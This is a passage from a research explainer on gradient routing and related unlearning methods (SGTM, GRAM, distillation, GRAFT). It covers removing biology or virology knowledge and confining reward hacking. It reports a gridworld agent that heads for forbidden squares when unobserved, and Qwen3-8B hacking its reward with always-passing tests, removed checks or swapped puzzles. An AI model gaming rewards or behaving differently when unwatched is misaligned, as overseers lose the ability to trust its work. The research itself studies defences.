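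Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0. Its prediction is w₁ + w₂, the target is always 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With a step size of 0.5, each weight that receives the gradient moves by half the current error.

The first three examples are labelled and can update only w₂. The error starts at 1 and each update halves it, so w₂ moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The fourth example is unlabelled and can update both weights. The error is now only 0.125, so each weight increases by just 0.0625, which brings the prediction to exactly 1. Deleting w₂ then removes almost everything the model learned, leaving a prediction of 0.0625.

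Now suppose w₂ had been switched off in the forward pass on the unlabelled example. The prediction would have been 0 and the error 1, and w₁ would have moved by 0.5, eight times as far. This is roughly what happens in DEMix, where the forest MLPs don't run on unlabelled forest stories and so can't reduce the error there. With partial labels, deleting the forest MLPs improved DEMix's predictions on forest stories, because the remaining MLPs had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and from the much larger retain set.

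The toy model makes the method look better than it is by putting the labelled examples first. If the unlabelled example comes first, both weights move to 0.5, the error is already zero, and the model learns nothing from the labelled examples. Deleting w₂ then removes only half of what the model learned. The story experiment mixed labelled and unlabelled stories. If half the examples in the toy model are labelled, the order is random and the steps are very small, w₁ ends up at about 1/3, because w₂ learns from every example and w₁ from only half of them. With filtering, w₁ would eventually reach 1. Absorption therefore still helps when the data are mixed, but less than when the labelled examples come first.

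The toy model also leaves out most of what makes the problem hard. Both of its weights serve a single task, whereas the original neurons in a real model also have to learn everything in the retain set. Its labelled and unlabelled examples are identical, so whatever it learns from one applies fully to the other, but in the California experiment a feature for one state had to be useful for predicting others. Finally, w₁ can't come to depend on w₂ in a way that makes deletion harm other tasks.

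Absorption fits the results but remains a hypothesis, because the team mostly measured losses and did not track features as they formed. The comparison with DEMix is probably the best evidence for it, although DEMix differs in other ways, such as training its forest MLPs on much less data.

### Twenty virology tokens

The largest model in the paper has 0.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. The team added about half of the forget set from WMDP-bio, a benchmark for removing hazardous biological knowledge, to ensure that the training data included some virology. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine", "DNA", "herpes" and "cell", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers.

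After training, they deleted those neurons and fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps. They then simulated an attack by retraining the model on two virology documents for 20 steps, and recorded the lowest virology loss it reached.

| Text | Loss before deletion | Rise after deletion | Rise after all retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 1.638 | 0.171 |
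| General text | 2.925 | 1.939 | 0.032 |

A rise of 0.182 means the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability than before, on a geometric average. On general text, the drop is about 3%. The rise on virology is nearly as large without the 20 routed tokens, so the model also became worse at predicting other tokens. This also appears to be absorption, since the routed tokens were a small sample of virology vocabulary.

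The middle column is less encouraging. Immediately after the deletion, the loss rose more on general text than on virology, so the deleted neurons were important to the whole model. Virology did worse than general text only after retraining, and the two were retrained on different amounts of data. Each of the 32 steps on general text used 128 sequences, about 4,000 in all, whereas the virology retraining repeated the same two documents. Virology might have recovered further with more varied data. When a reader pointed this out, the team retrained the model on its original mixture of data instead. The loss on general text nearly returned to its old value, while the virology loss stayed about 0.1 above its old value.

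That is reasonable evidence that routing made virology harder to relearn, but much weaker evidence that the model had become safe, because a model could still know a good deal of virology after a 17% drop in the probability of the right word. The team also had no filtered model of this size to compare with, so it isn't clear how much knowledge a perfect removal would have taken away.

### What routing costs

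In the story experiment, the model's performance on the retain set worsened in proportion to how much data the team routed. The printed samples show the decline. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained without forest stories wrote fluently but seemed to lack any knowledge of what an oak was. In one sample it made the oak a character called Bob, who went to the shop for thread. The model produced by Expand, Route, Ablate continued with "So one day it got a yummy", and in another sample it still mentioned squirrels and a branch. It also made mistakes in a story unrelated to trees, where a girl "saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

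Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) independently found a similar problem in *Memorization Sinks*. They wanted to isolate passages that a language model had memorised because they occurred repeatedly in its training data. They adapted the method of Cloud and colleagues, sending gradients from repeated passages to one set of neurons and gradients from all other text to another. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and had a significantly worse validation loss even before they deleted anything. Deleting the memorisation neurons worsened the loss further, and the damage grew as training went on.

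Ghosal and colleagues attribute the second problem to co-adaptation. All the neurons take part in the forward pass, so the general neurons learn to rely on the memorisation neurons. This is awkward because absorption also requires the routed neurons to be active on other data. However, their version was stricter than the one in the story experiment, where Cloud and colleagues let retain data update every neuron, so the general parts of the model lost less training signal. Memorised passages may also be harder to isolate than a topic, since a model predicts an ordinary story largely with its general knowledge of language.

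Later designs reduce these drawbacks by training the model to work without the routed part. In *Memorization Sinks*, some neurons learn from all the text, while each repeated passage has its own additional set that is switched off for other passages. Removing these additional neurons left the model with a validation loss matching that of ordinary training, and closed more than half of the gap in loss between memorised and unseen passages. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module for each sensitive subject and occasionally switches on a random module during training on general text, so that the core works with or without it. On a set of simple stories, the resulting model did as well on the general stories as an ordinary model does after 94% of its training, compared with 96% for filtered models. In models of up to 5 billion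 parameters, the results stayed close to those of data filtering. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses routing in reinforcement learning, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The original method is also sensitive to its settings. A developer has to choose which tokens to route, which neurons to send them to and how strongly to mask the rest. The multiplier for routed tokens in the original neurons was as low as −0.75 in the story model but practically zero (−0.00000005) in the virology model. When the team tried routing to attention heads instead of MLP neurons, deletion badly hurt performance on the data the model was supposed to retain. They compare choosing the masks to designing a network's architecture, where people rely on intuition and small trial runs. In a forum post about the method, also called *Gradient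 Routing*, the team worried that this much tuning might be too expensive for larger models. They thought the whole approach was most likely to fail because adding useful structure would reduce performance too much to compete with ordinary training.

Routing by single tokens is a crude way to select a subject. The virology experiment treated "cell" as a virology word whether the text was about an infected cell or a prison cell. The team was surprised by how well this worked, and expected some problems to need masks that depend on the whole passage.

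### Entangled capabilities

Better masks may not help when two capabilities depend on the same features. Cloud and colleagues call such capabilities entangled. For example, defending computer systems takes many of the same skills as attacking them, and much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If a model learns one set of features for both the harmful and the harmless use, a developer can't delete them for one and keep them for the other. Forcing the model to learn two separate sets would probably make it less efficient, as it did with the digits.

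The team also argues for routing on the grounds that capabilities are entangled. A developer could filter out all text about biological weapons, but the model might still work out enough from general biology. Filtering out general biology too would make the model useless to biologists. Routing might isolate a narrower set of skills than filtering can. The team concedes that removing a capability may unavoidably harm whatever is entangled with it, and claims only that routing plausibly offers a better trade-off.

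The virology experiment doesn't settle this. Several of the routed tokens, such as "gene", "cell" and "DNA", belong to ordinary biology, and the team didn't report how well the final model handled harmless biology compared with other subjects. Loss on general text rose only slightly, but it could have risen much more on the small part of that text about biology.

For entangled skills, Cloud and colleagues suggest routing a disposition instead of a capability. They define a capability as the processing a network needs in order to do something, such as finding a weakness in a program, and a disposition as the processing that determines whether it does so. A model could keep the skills that hacking and security research share, and lose only the tendency to hack. They expect dispositions to be easier to isolate, but once one is deleted, another part of the network has to act in the situations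 it used to handle. That part's training gives no particular reason to expect it to act well there. Further training could teach it to, but might also bring the unwanted disposition back. The team tested this idea only in a small gridworld.

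## Gradient routing with mislabelled data

In the forest and virology experiments, gradient routing made models noticeably worse in general and needed a lot of tuning. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM), developed in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They wanted to know how well it works when data is mislabelled.

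Data filtering works well with perfect labels, but a classifier that finds nearly all the harmful text usually discards a lot of harmless text too. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous documents. Only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and using it removes over 8% of the training data.

### Forget and retain parameters

SGTM reserves a small part of every transformer layer for the knowledge a developer may want to remove. In the main experiments, this part is one of the layer's 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons. Their weights are the forget parameters, and the rest of the network's weights are the retain parameters.

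The developer labels the documents that are clearly about the topic and some that clearly are not, and leaves the others unlabelled. The label determines how the model trains on each document:

| Training text | Forward pass | Gradients set to zero | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole model runs | Those of the retain parameters | Forget only |
| Unlabelled | Whole model runs | None | Both |
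| Labelled retain | Runs with the forget parameters at zero | None | Retain only |

After training, the developer permanently sets the forget parameters to zero. This should damage the model less than in the original method, because the model trained without those parameters on the labelled retain text. Harmful documents that the classifier missed are among the unlabelled text and can update any parameter. SGTM relies on absorption to concentrate what the model learns from them in the forget parameters.

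Cloud and colleagues had masked the derivatives of activations, which also changes the derivatives in earlier layers, because backpropagation reaches them through those activations. Suppose that raising an early forget parameter by one unit raises the loss by 2 through a later forget neuron and lowers it by 3 through a later retain neuron. The true derivative is −1, so training should increase the parameter. Masking the derivative at the retain neuron removes the −3 and leaves 2, so training decreases the parameter and makes the prediction worse. SGTM computes all the derivatives as usual and only then discards the updates to the retain parameters, so the early parameter still gets the correct derivative of −1.

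Masking activations also lets a neuron's output weights learn from the forget text. These weights determine what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and they come after the masked activation, so the mask stops only the input weights from learning. SGTM stops both sets of weights from learning from the forget text.

### Removing Spanish

The first test used a model with 64 million parameters and 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. The aim was to keep the model's English and remove its Spanish. To simulate labelling errors, the team moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data.

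Deleting part of a network can make some words extremely improbable, which raises the loss even if the knowledge remains. The team therefore trained a small correction for each token's probability before measuring anything, using text in both languages, and did the same for the filtered models. This makes the results easier to trust than those of the forest experiment, where the negative masks might have suppressed words just as superficially.

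At every error rate tested, SGTM had a lower loss on English and a higher loss on Spanish than the original form of routing. It also had a higher Spanish loss than filtering whenever the labels missed any Spanish. When they missed 1% of it, SGTM left the model almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. The model's English was somewhat worse than the filtered model's, at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

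The team also varied how often the labels marked English as Spanish. Filtering could match SGTM's forgetting only when the classifier caught every Spanish story, and SGTM's advantage was especially large when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of them.

Real errors may be harder to deal with, because a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of documents, and the documents it catches may teach the model little about the ones it misses. Ward and colleagues likewise distinguish their own experiments, in which the monitors have systematic blind spots, from earlier work on random label noise. Spanish is also easy to isolate, because it shares much less vocabulary with English than hazardous biology does with ordinary biology.

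### Leakage

Shilov and colleagues wanted to measure how much the model still learns from unlabelled Spanish after the deletion. They trained ordinary models on all the English and various amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. They could then look up how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need in order to do as well as a given SGTM model, and define

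leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model saw)

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 0.965 million Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

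The team repeated the measurement with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, and the larger models leaked less at every error rate. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. If the trend continues, gradient routing would have an advantage over filtering. Research on data poisoning suggests that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so a filter would have to become more accurate to give the same protection.

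But the models span only a factor of eight in size, and the larger ones also trained on more text, so it isn't clear which reduced the leakage. The team also measured leakage without the correction for improbable tokens, so any superficial damage from the deletion would raise the Spanish loss and make the leakage look smaller than it is. Even low leakage can matter when many documents are missed. At a leakage of 0.01, a model would learn as much from a billion missed tokens as from 10 million ordinary ones, which might be enough for a model that learns quickly.

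### Where unlabelled text is learned

Low leakage is what absorption predicts, but it doesn't show that absorption is the cause. The team therefore checked which parameters unlabelled text would update. They took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories in both languages with all masking switched off, and computed the gradients. To compare sets of parameters of very different sizes, they used the relative gradient norm

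‖∇θ‖ / ‖θ‖

which is the length of the gradient divided by the length of the parameter vector.

By this measure, Spanish stories mainly updated the forget parameters and English stories mainly updated the retain parameters. This suggests that localisation reinforces itself, because each unlabelled Spanish story mostly strengthens the features learned from labelled ones, and the model relies on them even more for the next story. Cloud and colleagues had inferred absorption mainly from losses, so this is more direct evidence for it.

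The evidence for self-reinforcement is incomplete. The retain parameters received only slightly larger updates from English than from Spanish. This is hard to reconcile with a leakage below 0.02, and the team suggests that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The team also examined a finished model that had trained with every Spanish story labelled, whereas self-reinforcement is claimed to happen during training with many labels missing. Nobody has yet followed the gradients through such a run.

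### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a second, more realistic test, the team trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They took the labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier and added no artificial errors, because articles about medicine or the environment may already contain plenty of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

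Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the team converted them into compute. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form

loss = a · C^(−b)

where C is the amount of compute used in training. A compute penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% less compute.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
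| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept considerably more of the related subjects than the strict filter. It had a penalty of about 5% on general knowledge (the paper also gives 6%), whereas the filtered models improved because all the runs used the same amount of compute and the filtered runs trained on other text in place of the removed biology. At equal general loss, SGTM also had the highest biology loss of the three. Repeating the experiment with articles on the military and warfare gave a similar pattern.

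The original form of routing did much worse. Its final losses were about the same as those the weakly filtered model had reached 20% of the way through training. The comparison may be unfair to this method, since the team gave every method the same number of forget neurons and heads, whereas Cloud and colleagues had needed to tune their masks for each problem. A variant resembling *Memorization Sinks* preserved general knowledge better than SGTM, but had a worse trade-off between forgetting and retention than SGTM or either filter.

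The biology penalty was already 85% before the team deleted anything, and deletion raised it to 99%. Labelled biology articles could train only the small set of forget parameters, so the full model never learned the subject well. Much of SGTM's success here therefore comes from preventing the model from learning biology, rather than from deleting what it had learned. This matters only if a developer also wants a full version for trusted users. With more forget neurons and some shared parameters, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the penalty afterwards was only 88%, lower than with either filter.

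### Relearning

To test how easily an attacker could restore the biology knowledge, the team fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model. A model unlearned with RMU, included for comparison, recovered in 50 steps, using 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and SGTM and the strictly filtered model each took 350, or 92 million biology tokens. To restore either of the last two, an attacker would need about two thirds as much biology text as the whole training set contained (about 137 million tokens).

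SGTM was therefore seven times as resistant to relearning as RMU, but RMU is known to be easy to reverse, and filtering is a better standard. SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge might also have slowed its relearning. To check this, the team stopped training the filtered models early, when their general loss matched SGTM's, and then fine-tuned them. SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, although its biology loss fell faster at first. Some of the biology had apparently only been suppressed, but most of it was about as hard to restore as if the labelled articles had been left out of training.

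### Does the location matter?

Removing knowledge by confining it to one place also faces a more basic objection. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, reports research in which editing randomly chosen regions of a network worked as well as editing the regions thought to hold the knowledge. If this is generally true, it isn't obvious what routing gains by choosing a location.

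*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that rules out the explanation that these methods look for the knowledge in the wrong place. An advocate of routing could offer that explanation because the methods search after training, whereas routing fixes the location before the model learns anything.

They used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and a set of questions about fictitious authors. They chose a random 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream, and let training on the questions to be forgotten update only those vectors. They then tried to unlearn the answers by editing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. They tested four unlearning methods on both models, using two measures of success. Editing the same vectors made no significant difference in any of the 16 comparisons, with all p-values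 above 0.3.

The location was fixed in advance and known exactly, but this didn't help. The remaining difference from gradient routing is how the knowledge is removed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the chosen region until the model stopped giving the answers. When they edited the wrong region, the vectors that had learned the answers didn't change, so the edits must have counteracted them from elsewhere. SGTM instead deletes the region, and deleting a different 64 neurons would presumably not make a model forget Spanish. The location may matter little for changing a model's outputs, but quite a lot for whether the knowledge can come back.

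In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used gradient masks to store personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then applied existing unlearning methods and scored how well the weight changes picked out the correct weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. An "oracle" method allowed to edit only the correct weights scored 0.915.

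SimNPO was nearly as good as the oracle at stopping the model from giving out the addresses, which agrees with Lee and Hwang's result. But when the team fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times, the oracle model leaked the fewest. For numerical details, SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so editing the right weights may not fully explain its advantage even on the addresses.

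Other evidence suggests that the internal arrangement of knowledge matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that the robustness of unlearning depends strongly on how the components to edit are chosen. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) uses SGTM on the same Wikipedia task, varying the share of training steps with masking from none to all. It concludes that unlearning damages other knowledge more when the representations are entangled.

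The advocate's reply seems to hold for a model that uses routing from the start of pretraining and is trained to work without the part a developer will delete, but it fails for a model that already has the knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies SGTM's masking rule to a pretrained mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative MLPs called experts. Masking kept new text on the target topic from updating the original experts, but it didn't remove the knowledge already in them. The score for target knowledge in the retained parameters was 68.4% with masking alone, and fell only to 64.3% when the experimenters added two mechanisms for moving the knowledge out.

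### Starting again with a new network

Distillation, which means training one network to imitate another's outputs, doesn't depend on knowing where a capability is stored. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), again including Cloud and Turner, combine it with ordinary unlearning. They first suppress a capability in a trained model, then train a randomly initialised network to imitate the suppressed model. The new network learns the model's remaining behaviour but acquires little of the suppressed capability.

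They first showed why a new network is needed. They took a model with 100 million parameters that knew English and Korean, and fine-tuned it to imitate one that had never seen Korean until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they then trained it on Korean again, it learned the language much faster than the model that had never seen it. But a randomly initialised network trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as that model. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically and still differ a great deal in how easily they regain a capability.

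Training a new network is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old one. If θ is the list of the suppressed model's weights and N is a list of random numbers, the damaged network has the weights

(1 − α)θ + αβN

α controls how much of the old network is lost, and β controls the size of the noise. The damaged network is then repaired by training it to imitate the suppressed model. A larger α makes the network harder to retrain on the forbidden material, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

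The results on a pretrained model were less impressive. In Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, the method made hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The team suspected they had repaired the model on too little text, only 0.015% as much as its original training data.

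Distillation is more practical for developers who already have a trained model, especially if they were going to distil it into a cheaper one anyway. It also needs far fewer labels than SGTM. But the result depends on how cleanly the first step separates the unwanted capability from the rest. In the arithmetic experiments, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, distillation worked less well after one unlearning method had also damaged addition and subtraction. SGTM needs no second training run, but developers have to decide before pretraining begins what to isolate.

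### Larger models and use by laboratories

Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. Their models were too small to produce meaningful scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, so the researchers measured only loss, which may not show whether someone could still get useful help from the model. Biology also probably made up a larger share of their training data than dangerous material does of a real training set. A rarer topic would provide fewer labelled examples for learning the features that absorption depends on.

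Later experiments have used larger models, such as those of Roland and colleagues with removable modules (a method they call GRAM), but they didn't repeat this one. Ward and colleagues used gradient routing in supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 32 billion parameters, which they believe is its largest use so far. They routed gradients into small adapters attached to a frozen pretrained model, so their results don't show whether routing can keep knowledge out of the rest of a network during pretraining.

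As of October 2026, no laboratory appears to have said publicly that it uses gradient routing in a deployed model. Anthropic presents GRAM as a way to offer advanced virology to a vetted biosecurity laboratory and withhold it from everyone else, without training two models. But Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

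Even perfect removal would not stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt. Other researchers have found that filtered models are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM, though they didn't test it. They regard the method as one layer of protection among several. A more capable model will probably be better at using a document in its prompt, so this weakness could get worse with scale even if leakage continues to fall.

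## Training experiments aimed at what an agent pursues

The gradient routing experiments described so far removed knowledge, such as Spanish or biology. A developer may also want to change what a system tries to do with the knowledge it keeps, which is closer to shard theory's original question. Cloud and colleagues made a first attempt at this in their 2024 paper, using a small reinforcement learner that could detect when its trainer was watching.

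### A gridworld with partial oversight

The agent moves around a five-by-five grid. At the start of each episode, the environment places the agent, a DIAMOND square and a GHOST square at random. The episode ends when the agent reaches DIAMOND or GHOST, or after 32 steps. The trainer wants the agent to go to DIAMOND and not to GHOST.

Each of the two squares is under oversight with probability p, independently of the other. If the agent reaches a square under oversight, the trainer learns which one it was. If the square is not under oversight, the trainer learns only that the agent reached one of the two. The agent sees the whole grid, including which squares are under oversight. This setup is meant to model an AI system that notices things its supervisors can't.

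Under these rules, no reward function can specify the behaviour the trainer wants. The agent can see which square is DIAMOND and which is GHOST, but the reward can depend only on what the trainer knows. When neither square is under oversight, reaching either one must therefore give the same reward, r. No value of r makes DIAMOND the better choice. If r is positive, the agent does best by going to the nearer square. If r is negative, it does best by avoiding both, and if r is zero, it has no reason to go to either.

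The team's "naive" baseline had this problem. It gave a reward of −1 for reaching a GHOST under oversight and +1 for reaching DIAMOND or an unidentified square. The agent learned to avoid GHOST under oversight and to go to a nearby GHOST otherwise. For example, suppose an unobserved GHOST is two steps away and DIAMOND is five, and a reward loses 3% of its value with each step, as in the team's evaluation. Reaching GHOST is then worth 0.97², or about 0.94, and reaching DIAMOND is worth 0.97⁵, or about 0.86. The agent therefore goes to GHOST, which is the best policy for the reward it was given.

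### Two experts and a gate

The agent trained with gradient routing contains two small networks, called experts, one for each kind of square. Both receive the full grid as input. A third network, the gate, computes a number g between 0 and 1 from the same input, and the experts' outputs are mixed as

g · (DIAMOND expert) + (1 − g) · (GHOST expert)

A final layer turns this mixture into probabilities for the four possible moves.

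This agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching either square, so the reward doesn't favour DIAMOND. The labels only affect which parts of the network learn from an episode. When an episode ends at a DIAMOND under oversight, the DIAMOND expert learns from it and the GHOST expert does not. An extra term in the loss trains the gate to rely on the DIAMOND expert in such episodes. When an episode ends at a GHOST under oversight, the experts swap roles. All other episodes update the whole network. After training, the team fixes g at 1, which switches off the GHOST expert.

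Unlabelled episodes can still strengthen the right expert, because the gate also scales the gradients. If g is 0.9 on the way to an unobserved DIAMOND, the gradient reaching the DIAMOND expert's output is nine times as large as the gradient reaching the GHOST expert's. A few labelled episodes could therefore be enough to start a division of labour that the unlabelled ones continue.

The team tested the agents on 512 random grids. With 5% oversight, the steered agent did about as well as the baselines with six times as much, and it had some success even with 1%. The comparison probably makes the baselines look better than they were, since they improved with more oversight largely because more of the test squares were also under oversight, and they behaved little better when unobserved.

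A second baseline discarded every episode whose ending the trainer couldn't identify. Below 40% oversight, the agent never learned to go to DIAMOND reliably, however long it trained. The remaining episodes were not a random sample of the agent's experience, so learning from them was not guaranteed to work.

To separate this problem from a shortage of data, the team trained an "oracle" agent on a random sample of episodes with every ending identified. At 10% oversight, the oracle needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent, but eventually overtook it. The routed agent fell short because it walked into GHOST whenever GHOST lay on the shortest path to DIAMOND, although it almost never headed for GHOST otherwise. Switching off the GHOST expert removed the agent's attraction to GHOST but did not create an aversion, because the agent's reward had never penalized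 reaching GHOST.

The method needed the gate as well as the routing. When the team fixed the gate at one half throughout training, the experts began to specialise but on average lost their specialisation later. With a gate but no routing, they didn't specialise reliably. The extra term in the loss also uses the labels, so the method does slightly more than mask gradients. But this term only trains the gate to pick an expert, and doesn't reward or penalise any of the agent's moves.

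The environment was also simpler than a real problem would be. The developers knew there were exactly two things to pursue, built an expert for each and assigned episodes to the experts by hand. Each expert could learn its own way of finding a path, so switching one off didn't remove something the other needed. Cloud and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic and narrow, and note that a network may not behave coherently after an active part is removed.

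### Mechanistic and behavioural supervision

The naive agent and the routed agent learned from the same kind of labels, but the trainer used them differently. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alex Cloud built a research agenda around this difference in *Selective modularity* (2025). They contrast mechanistic supervision with behavioural supervision, in which labels change what training rewards. Filtering out bad examples also counts as behavioural, because changing the training data changes the objective.

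Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud compare the choice to one faced by a teacher who can catch only some of the students who cheat. The teacher could act against those caught during the midterms, or wait and act at the final exam. Acting early changes behaviour directly, but the students may respond by cheating in ways the teacher can't see. They expect the same in training if slightly more misbehaviour earns a slightly better score and misbehaviour can become harder to detect in small steps, because training then has a continuous path from open to hidden misbehaviour.

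Mechanistic supervision doesn't create this path, but they concede that it is cruder. A gradient mask can only determine which parameters learn, so it can't teach an agent to avoid something the way a penalty can. The routed agent's tendency to walk through GHOST is a small example of this limitation.

### Routing different rewards to different parameters

The most ambitious proposal in *Selective modularity* extends the gridworld to problems where the true reward is a sum of several terms, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The trainer observes each term only some of the time, and whether it is observable may depend on what the agent does. For example, an AI system might tamper with the evidence. As in the gridworld, no reward function based on the available observations can fully specify the desired behaviour.

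The idea is to let each reward term update its own part of the network. If gₖ is the ordinary policy gradient computed from term k alone, mₖ is a mask of zeros and ones over the parameters θ, and η is the step size, the update can be written as

change in θ = η · (m₁ ⊙ g₁ + m₂ ⊙ g₂ + … + mₙ ⊙ gₙ)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a network has two parameters, the gradient for helpfulness is (0.4, 0.2) and the gradient for honesty is (−0.1, 0.3). With a step size of 1, ordinary training changes the parameters by the sum, (0.3, 0.5). If helpfulness may update only the first parameter and honesty only the second, the change is (0.4, 0.3).

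The stated aim is to "localize different motivations" so that a developer can later strengthen or remove them. The update rule ensures that only the honesty reward trains the second parameter, but it doesn't guarantee that the parameter encodes a motivation to be honest. It might instead encode a habit of adding caveats, for example. Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud don't yet know how several such updates would interact, and ask whether the process has a stable end point.

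They also suggest a more concrete project on reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. A developer would let a language model learn to hack its reward, confine the hacking to one region of the network and then delete that region. If the region had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards, deleting it might also prevent hacking in situations absent from training. They propose trying the same with sycophancy and dishonesty.

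Another option is to protect part of a model from training on a particular task. For example, a developer might use interpretability tools to find the part that reasons about people, and block reinforcement learning on mathematics problems from updating it. The model could then get better at mathematics without changing how it thinks about people. The developer would have to find the right region after pretraining, which the unlearning experiments suggest is difficult. They could avoid this search by using gradient routing during pretraining to control where that reasoning develops.

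Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud repeat the earlier worry about lost performance and add that the structures they can create might not matter for safety. Gates could interfere with absorption if they switch off the harmful module on harmful data, which is the problem DEMix had. Motives are also hard to label, because whether a statement is honest depends on the model's beliefs as well as the statement's content.

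Much of the case for shaping motives seems to depend on the distinction between capabilities and dispositions. In their agenda, Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud are also unsure how to define either precisely enough to measure it, or whether the distinction will help anyone design better methods. The gridworld experiment doesn't settle this, because each expert could contain both the ability to find its square and the tendency to go there.

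### Deleting a tendency to hack rewards

In 2026, Ward and colleagues, including Turner and Cloud, carried out a version of the reward hacking project. When Cloud and colleagues discussed the original method with readers, one of them had doubted that fine-tuning could achieve their more ambitious alignment goals, because a trained model already has established ways of representing concepts. Ward and colleagues partly avoid this problem by leaving the pretrained weights unchanged and adding new neurons for whatever the model learns next.

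Their method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons to every MLP, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. As the model trains, a monitor reads its responses and flags some of those that hack the reward. A flagged response still receives its full reward, but only the forget adapter learns from it, with a gradient twice the usual size. Both adapters learn from unflagged responses. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

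The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This needed an adjustment. Suppose a group contains a flagged hack with a reward of 1, an honest correct answer with a reward of 1, and two wrong answers with rewards of 0. The average is 0.5, so the three unflagged responses score +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 relative to it. These add up to −0.5, so the retain adapter would on balance learn to make its own responses less likely, just because a hack had raised the average. GRAFT leaves flagged responses out of the average, which becomes 1/3. The three scores are then +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which add up to zero. (GRPO also divides the scores by their spread, which doesn't affect this.)

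At each training step, the team also trained the model in an "anchor" environment where it cannot hack. Only the retain adapter is active there, so the model practices working without the part that will be removed, much as in the later designs for removing knowledge.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle. The model receives a list of integers and has to combine them into an expression that equals a target, using each integer once. It returns a short program as its solution and a second program that tests it, and gets full reward if the solution passes the test. The model can easily hack this setup by returning a test that always passes, removing the check that it used each integer once, or replacing the puzzle with an easier one. The monitor catches every instance of the first hack and none of the others.

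The model already hacked 4.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, because the team had fine-tuned it on data from earlier work to make its exploration of hacks more consistent. The methods then led to quite different results:

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Always-passing tests in most responses; two of three runs collapsed |
| Penalty for flagged responses | No always-passing tests, but the check removed in about 26% of responses |
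| Same adapters and anchor, no routing | Hacking in about 22% of responses |
| GRAFT before deletion | Always-passing tests in up to 38% of responses |
| GRAFT after deletion | Almost no hacking of any kind |

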